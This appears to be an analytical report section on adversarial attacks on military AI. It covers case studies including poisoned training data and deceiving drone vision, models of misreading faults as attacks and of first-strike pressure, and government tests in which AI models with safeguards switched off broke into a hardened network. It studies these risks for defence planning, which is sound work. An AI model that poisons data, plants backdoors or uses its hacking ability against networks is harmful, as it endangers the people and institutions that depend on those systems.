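| Patterns printed to hide a Jeep from a drone, 2022 | Experiment | Data (the scene in front of the camera) | Control of the vehicle or its route; the testers also knew the models completely | Not tested | Not tested | Distance, which blurred the patterns |
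| False report about a Chinese ship, 2026 | Accident | Model | None; to cause it on purpose, perhaps a false web page | Yes, but only with aircraft in the air | Unknown, but before any boarding | Officials who checked the original intelligence |
| 250 poisoned documents, 2025 | Experiment | Data (training text) | A way to get text into the training data | Only once the trigger appeared | Not tested | The models never left the laboratory |
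| Strikes on Amazon data centres, 2026 | Attack | Computing | The sites' locations and drones that could reach them | At once | About a day for the quickest customers, over six months for the sites, never for some data | Copies of data in other regions |
| Forged report of explosions at the White House, 2013 | Attack | Data (news) | One Twitter account | Within minutes | Ten minutes | A quick denial and willing buyers |
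| False meter readings in a power grid, 2009 | Experiment | Data (meter readings) | The grid's layout and control of the right meters | Not with the standard check | Not tested | It was a simulation |
| False alarm of a missile attack, 1983 | Accident | Data (satellite readings) | None | An officer thought so, but was not sure | Probably minutes | The officer's doubts, and radars that found nothing |

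Neither of the two real attacks required knowledge of machine learning. Researchers have shown that more sophisticated attacks can work, but the researchers had advantages that an enemy would often lack. None of the seven cases is a confirmed instance of an enemy deceiving a trained model in war. Some, including the 1983 alarm and the standard check on meter readings, did not involve a trained model. The cases are therefore better evidence about the danger of relying on automated information than about AI in particular.

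Damage that was easy to notice took the longest to repair. Amazon knew at once that its buildings were on fire, but it was still replacing equipment in September. False information was harder to recognise, but did little more harm once somebody had exposed it. A quick correction helps only if nobody has yet done anything irreversible, such as launching a ballistic missile. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials could still call off the boarding.

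In all four real events, the harm stayed limited because people had something to turn to that the fault or attack had not reached. Officials had the original intelligence about the ship, Soviet officers had ground radars, some of Amazon's customers had copies of their data abroad, and the White House could still speak to reporters. This is encouraging, but seven selected cases cannot show how often such safeguards work. Governments hide many of their failures, and the table cannot include attacks that nobody noticed.

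### Two readings of the danger

Two studies published in 2026 draw different conclusions about what such weaknesses mean for war. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence*, which the British foreign ministry commissioned, draws on five scenarios and treats attacks on AI as a threat to strategic stability.

RAND argues that AI's vulnerability could make British defence less credible. A government's promise to defend an ally deters less if both the ally and the enemy doubt that the government's command software would survive the first day of a war, even if nobody has attacked the software yet. Besides the attacker's advantage and the difficulty of telling faults from attacks, RAND warns that cheap tools could let non-state groups carry out such attacks, which would give investigators more suspects.

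Kunertova led the other study, for the Atlantic Council and NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. It drew on published material, interviews, a private workshop in Washington and a set of future scenarios. She concludes that military AI has the same kinds of weakness as other computer systems, but an attack can do more harm once an army depends on AI to see, decide and act. In the scenario she considers most plausible, good security habits and reliable electricity keep the problems manageable.

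The experts in Kunertova's study judged people to be the most vulnerable element, because they fall for deceptive emails, trust machines too much and lose skills they no longer practise. Data and algorithms ranked second, followed by computing power. The experts thought the most likely attacks were blinding surveillance sensors, spreading confusing information, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers' laboratories.

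The low ranking for computing power looks doubtful after the Gulf strikes, which took place four weeks before the report came out. The ranking of people is easier to defend, but people were also the main safeguard in several of the seven cases. Replacing them with software would remove sources of error, but also chances to catch errors.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies is about emphasis. Kunertova's claim that the weaknesses are not of a new kind does not refute the RAND study, because an old kind of weakness can still threaten strategic stability. Both studies also warn that faults and attacks are hard to tell apart, and recommend that armed forces prepare backups.

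The sources disagree about escalation. Kunertova argues that governments respond to an attack according to its target, damage and casualties, whether or not AI was involved. Participants in her workshop considered an imagined attack on the Baltic region by a large number of AI-enabled drones. They preferred to respond with diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks, and lasers or microwaves. They thought a nuclear explosion designed to destroy electronics was the least likely response and the most escalatory.

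That exercise tested how NATO might respond to an enemy's AI, whereas RAND considers attacks on a country's own AI. A government that has lost its surveillance software may not know what damage it has suffered, so it can't easily base its response on that. RAND has the better argument on this point. Kunertova accepts that losing a live picture of events during a crisis could lead to misjudgement, and that disabling AI that a unit depends on may justify a stronger response than an ordinary cyberattack would.

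The studies also differ over how much to tell an opponent. RAND recommends clear red lines and channels for talking to adversaries. Kunertova wants NATO members to agree on their limits among themselves without disclosing exactly what they are, and to keep the inner workings of their AI secret. A government could combine the two approaches by hiding its models' designs, which makes the models harder to attack, and disclosing its red lines, since an opponent is more likely to cross a hidden one by mistake.

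Kunertova also suggests giving commanders authority in advance to respond when time is short, and not shifting NATO's limits because an opponent claims an attack was an accident. Keeping the limits fixed would discourage false excuses, but the claim might be true, and a commander with a few minutes to decide would struggle to find out.

### Telling a fault from an attack

A hypothetical example shows how hard this judgement can be. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any week that an enemy attacks an AI-enabled surveillance system, and that an attack always disables it. In a week without an attack, there is a 5% chance that an accident disables it. Over 1,000 weeks, the owner should expect about 10 attacks and 50 accidents, so the chance that any one failure is an attack is about 17% (10 in 60).

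If *a* is the weekly chance of an attack and *f* is the chance of an accidental failure in a week without one, the calculation is:

probability that a failure is an attack = *a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *f*)

If engineers reduce accidental failures from 5% to 0.5%, there will be about 5 accidents for every 10 attacks, and the probability that a given failure was caused by an attack rises to about 67%. Greater reliability makes attacks easier to recognise, but also makes any failure, even an accidental one, look more like an attack. The table also covers two higher probabilities of attack.

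| Chance of an attack in the week | Accidents in 5% of other weeks | Accidents in 0.5% of other weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 67% |
| 2% | 29% | 80% |
| 10% | 69% | 96% |

Greater reliability could therefore lead to more mistaken retaliation. Suppose the chance of attack is 1% each week and the owner retaliates whenever an attack is more likely than not. With the unreliable system, the owner never retaliates, and the 10 attacks go unanswered. With the reliable system, the owner retaliates after every failure and is wrong about 5 times in 1,000 weeks. An owner who already retaliated after every failure would benefit from greater reliability, because mistakes would fall from about 50 to 5.

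The last row of the table shows why the same fault is more dangerous in a crisis. Officials who believe the chance of an attack has risen to 10% will probably blame the enemy when a system fails, even an unreliable one. But accidents may also become more common in a crisis, as staff work longer hours and the system operates in new conditions. If accidents now happen in 20% of weeks without an attack, the chance that a failure is an attack is about 36%. Officials who still used the peacetime accident rate of 5% would put it at 69%.

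Other evidence can help distinguish an attack from an accident more than greater reliability can. Suppose investigators find altered files after 80% of attacks but only 5% of accidents. If they find such files after the unreliable system fails, the probability of an attack rises from 17% to about 76%. If they don't, it falls to about 4%. Owners therefore need records that an intruder in the main system cannot change, and people who know how to read them. RAND recommends reviewing serious incidents and sharing more information with allies, which could also give officials better estimates of how often each system fails by accident.

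But an investigation takes time, and a skilled attacker could imitate a common fault. The owner also has to work out who was responsible. If there is a 67% chance that a failure was an attack, and the main rival carries out 60% of such attacks, there is only about a 40% chance that the rival caused the failure.

Stock exchanges respond to sudden failures by halting trading while people check what happened. CNAS's *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020) compares crashes caused by trading programs with feedback that could arise between military systems, and notes that markets now have rules to limit such crashes. Rival armies have no equivalent authority that can stop both sides. The nearest substitute is a hotline between their commanders, which works only if each believes enough of what the other says.

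### The incentive to strike first

A country has more reason to strike first when it would fight much worse without its AI than with it. Suppose two countries each value peace at 100. A country that strikes first disables the other's AI and wins, but it suffers losses in the war and ends up with 70. A country that is struck first has to fight without its AI and ends up with 20.

Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B is about to strike. If A waits, its average result is 100 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p*. If *p* is above 37.5%, this average is below 70, and A does better by striking first. A would then start a war out of fear even though both countries prefer peace.

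B can do the same calculation, so A's fear gives B a reason to be afraid as well. Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* connects this with a warning from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy. If each side thinks waiting will leave it more vulnerable, both may feel pressure to attack, even if neither is aggressive.

A fallback mode reduces the pressure to strike first. Suppose A practises fighting without its AI, so that being struck first leaves it with 50 instead of 20. A should now strike first only if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to attack. If B also has a fallback mode, disabling B's AI achieves less, and A's result from striking first might fall from 70 to 60, which would raise the threshold to 80%.

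The example assumes that attacks on AI always work. If A had only an even chance of disabling B's AI and ended up with 40 when it failed, striking first would be worth 55 on average, and the threshold without fallback modes would rise from 37.5% to about 56%. Attacks that are hard to test in advance, such as data poisoning, should therefore tempt a cautious government less than missiles aimed at a data centre.

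But hidden access to an enemy's system may not last. An engineer could remove a backdoor by accident when retraining a model, or close the route an intruder used to enter the network. A government that had spent years getting this access might want to use it early in a crisis, before it disappeared. The government would have less reason to act early if it could regain access quickly.

RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?* applies a similar argument to command and control as a whole. Leaders who doubt that their command system and retaliatory forces would survive an attack may have a reason to act first. According to the study, present trends are potentially destabilising, and disruption is likely to work best against forces whose land, sea and air units need to coordinate constantly. Spreading command systems over many places can make defence more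 credible, but the risks created by commercial suppliers and pressure for speed may outweigh that benefit.

These incentives are most dangerous where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, because an attack meant to slow an army's AI could also blind a nuclear warning system. The invented values leave out much that leaders care about, including allies, public opinion and their own survival, and few leaders would start a war on the basis of such a calculation alone. For the incentives to matter, losing AI would also have to change the likely outcome of the war, and nobody has shown this for a whole army. The calculation is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a war.

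### What a fallback mode costs

Duplicating everything would be very expensive, so armies have to choose what they most need to keep working. Kunertova advises NATO to keep practised secondary systems for passing on information, rather than reproduce every digital procedure. She suggests storing shielded generators, fuel and radios near where forces would need them, and using drones or balloons to relay signals if equipment on the ground fails. NATO would also have to trace which systems depend on the same cable, supplier or power station, because otherwise the backup could fail together with the main system.

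Protection is harder to justify for cheap weapons. Shielding a drone against electromagnetic attack adds cost and weight and shortens its flight time. If an army expects to lose the drone within days, it may do better to spend the money on extra drones. A headquarters or a data centre can carry much more protection and is harder to replace.

Training to work without AI takes time, but perhaps not very much. Suppose a headquarters works 20 days a month and spends one of them without AI, at 40% of its normal speed. It loses 60% of one day's work, or 3% of the month's. The practice might prevent a much larger loss if the AI failed in wartime. But commanders give up the 3% every month and may never see the benefit, so they will be tempted to cancel the exercise when they are busy.

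Staff also need practice with AI that still works but has lost some of its data. A separate Atlantic Council report argues that American forces should expect jamming, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites to cut their connections. It finds that the technology has developed faster than the rules on who may use it, and faster than the testing and training that would let troops trust it in those conditions. A unit that practises only with fully working AI or with none would be unprepared to decide which outputs to believe when some of the data is missing.

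Making the AI more resistant often reduces its performance too, and Saltini warns that correcting one weakness can make another worse. A simpler fallback, such as a paper map or a voice radio, avoids this problem because it does not use the model. But it is slower, and an army that switches to it while the enemy's AI still works may lose the initiative. The exercise without AI would at least show commanders how much slower the fallback is.

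A fallback mode can deter an opponent only if the opponent knows about it. A force can use public exercises to show that it still fights well without AI, and need not reveal how its models work. But if only one side can manage without AI, it might be more willing to attack the other's AI, since it would have less to fear from retaliation in kind.

### What military writings say about attacking AI

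Incentives matter more if armed forces already plan to attack an opponent's AI. Chinese strategists write about "intelligentized warfare". According to Watson, who works at an American defence department centre in Hawaii, the idea concerns AI in command, planning and information processing more than autonomous weapons. The aim is to understand events and act before the enemy can organise an effective response. Her account draws partly on a 2021 American study of Chinese military thinking.

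An army can gain this advantage by deciding faster or by slowing the enemy down. Chinese military writers developed the second approach, which they call system destruction warfare, before they took up AI. It means paralysing an enemy by breaking the connections between its sensors, commanders and weapons rather than destroying each of these in turn. Such an attack would cut an AI system off from its data without having to deceive the model. Watson also cites the Pentagon's 2023 cyber strategy as evidence of China's interest in networks that support mobilisation and the coordination of forces.

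According to Kunertova, electromagnetic weapons, including lasers and radio-frequency weapons, are important in Russian thinking. Russia is developing a strike system that combines electronic warfare with drones, hypersonic missiles and small nuclear warheads. All of these could damage the sensors, links and computers that AI depends on.

A nuclear explosion releases an electromagnetic pulse that can disable electronics, over an area as large as a continent if the explosion is high enough. Kunertova cites a 2017 report to an American commission for the disputed claim that many experts, in Russia and elsewhere, class such an attack as electronic or information warfare and would not apply the usual rules for nuclear weapons to it. The commission's task was to assess this threat, so it may have given the most alarming texts too much weight. Kunertova says that using such a weapon would be profoundly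 escalatory, whatever its users called it.

The American material mixes tests and proposals. DARPA's SABER programme attacks American systems to find their weaknesses, although the findings could also help the United States attack similar systems elsewhere. Conti's plan for covert data poisoning is one army lawyer's proposal. In a report summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, RAND researchers urge the United States to develop AI tools for deceiving an adversary's AI-enabled sensors.

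These writings concentrate on sensors, networks and the flow of data, and none sets out an official plan to corrupt an enemy's model. Such plans may well exist in secret, since publishing one would help the enemy prepare. But the public emphasis fits the seven cases, in which the real attackers also chose methods that required no knowledge of the model.

Differences in command could add to the danger by leading states to misread each other. RAND suggests that democracies often spread authority among many people, while more centralised states may prefer tightly controlled and automated chains of command. A government that automates much of its own response might assume that an opponent's sudden movement was also ordered from the top, when a local commander had made the decision. The concern is plausible, but the contrast is broad, and the United States is also automating much of its command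 work.

### Attackers who use AI

Planning an attack is only useful to a country that can carry it out. Sabotage from inside a control centre or a training database usually begins with a break-in, and AI is making break-ins easier. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) give some idea of how quickly AI may ease the shortage of skilled attackers that Sulmeyer describes.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) describes tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

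Passing the test also cost little. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 and time of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass the test.

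At these prices an attacker could afford many failures. If defenders stopped 19 of every 20 attempts, each success would cost about $3,400 on average. A state could try to break into hundreds of networks without needing hundreds of expert teams, though each failed attempt would give defenders another chance to notice the attack.

The test favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, and a setup error gave them access to internal systems that they should have had to reach on their own. Nobody was monitoring the network and responding to attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team.

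The cost also covers only the break-in. A saboteur who wanted to falsify a grid's meter readings would still need to know the grid's current layout, and one who wanted to poison a military model would need to know what data would reach it. AI might help an attacker find this information once inside, but the test did not measure that. Cheaper hacking also doesn't help much against systems with no connection to an outside network, which an attacker may need a spy to reach.

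Progress has nevertheless been fast. In April AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and concluded only that it could attack small, weakly defended networks after someone had gained access. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Three months earlier, it had estimated 8 months.

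Companies can restrict the models they run, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. In AISI's 2025 tests, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models overall at cyber tasks, and AISI later found a smaller gap. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match the most recent advances as quickly. If they do match them as quickly, groups with little money could have abilities like those of GPT-6.2 Astra within a year.

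Cheaper attacks would also make failures harder to interpret. In the example above, raising the weekly chance of an attack from 1% to 2% increases the probability that an attack caused a failure of the unreliable system from 17% to 29%. The number of possible attackers would also grow. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Black (2026) shares RAND's concern that AI could give more power to non-state groups. A government might become more confident that a failure was an attack but less sure who was responsible.

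### Whether forgoing AI is the greater risk

Supporters of military AI argue that a country without it could lose a war before its opponent needed to attack its software. Ukraine's drones are the strongest evidence for this view, because onboard guidance reportedly made them several times more likely to succeed. The Atlantic Council report adds that AI can help units cope with disruption by following targets after a drone loses contact with its operator or by piecing together incomplete reports. An army without AI would still depend on radios and satellites that an enemy could jam.

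AI may also help defenders protect their networks. RAND researchers, in work summarised by Homeland Security Newswire, expect it to make military networks more resistant to cyberattack in the long term, because defenders now struggle to check so many systems quickly enough. They accept that some attacks will always succeed. A country that refused to use AI for defence would have only human staff to stop AI-assisted attackers.

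Suppose an army performs at 100 without AI and at 150 with it, but at only 60 if its AI fails, because its staff have lost their old skills. On average, adopting AI is worthwhile as long as it is out of action less than about 56% of the time, so even a fairly unreliable system would qualify. If a fallback mode lowers performance to 145 when the AI works but keeps it at 90 when the AI fails, that threshold rises to about 82%.

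An average is a poor guide, however, when an enemy chooses when the AI fails. On the day of an attack, an army with no fallback mode would perform at 60 and might lose to one that had never adopted AI. One with a fallback mode would perform at 90, only slightly worse than if it had kept its old methods. The argument for adopting AI is therefore much stronger if the army also pays for a fallback mode.

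The size of AI's advantage is uncertain outside a few tasks. *Strategic competition in the age of AI* (Black, Eken and colleagues, 2024), a study for the British government, lists deep uncertainty about AI's effects among its main findings. In one of Kunertova's imagined futures, governments rush to adopt AI because they fear falling behind. The rush makes their rivals more afraid but gives no one a decisive advantage. A country that waited would lose little in that future, but it could lose a great deal if the advantage proved real.

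Governments can decide separately for each task whether to adopt AI now or wait. The case for adopting it quickly is strong in drone guidance, because the benefit is large, the enemy is already using it, and one failure usually affects one weapon. The case is much weaker for judging whether an enemy intends to launch nuclear weapons, because a rival would gain little from a model that nobody can properly test. The decision is harder for ranking targets or combining intelligence reports, because AI greatly reduces the staff needed but a single error can affect a whole campaign. For those tasks, the strongest reason to keep some experienced staff working without AI is that nobody could train replacements in the first week of a war.
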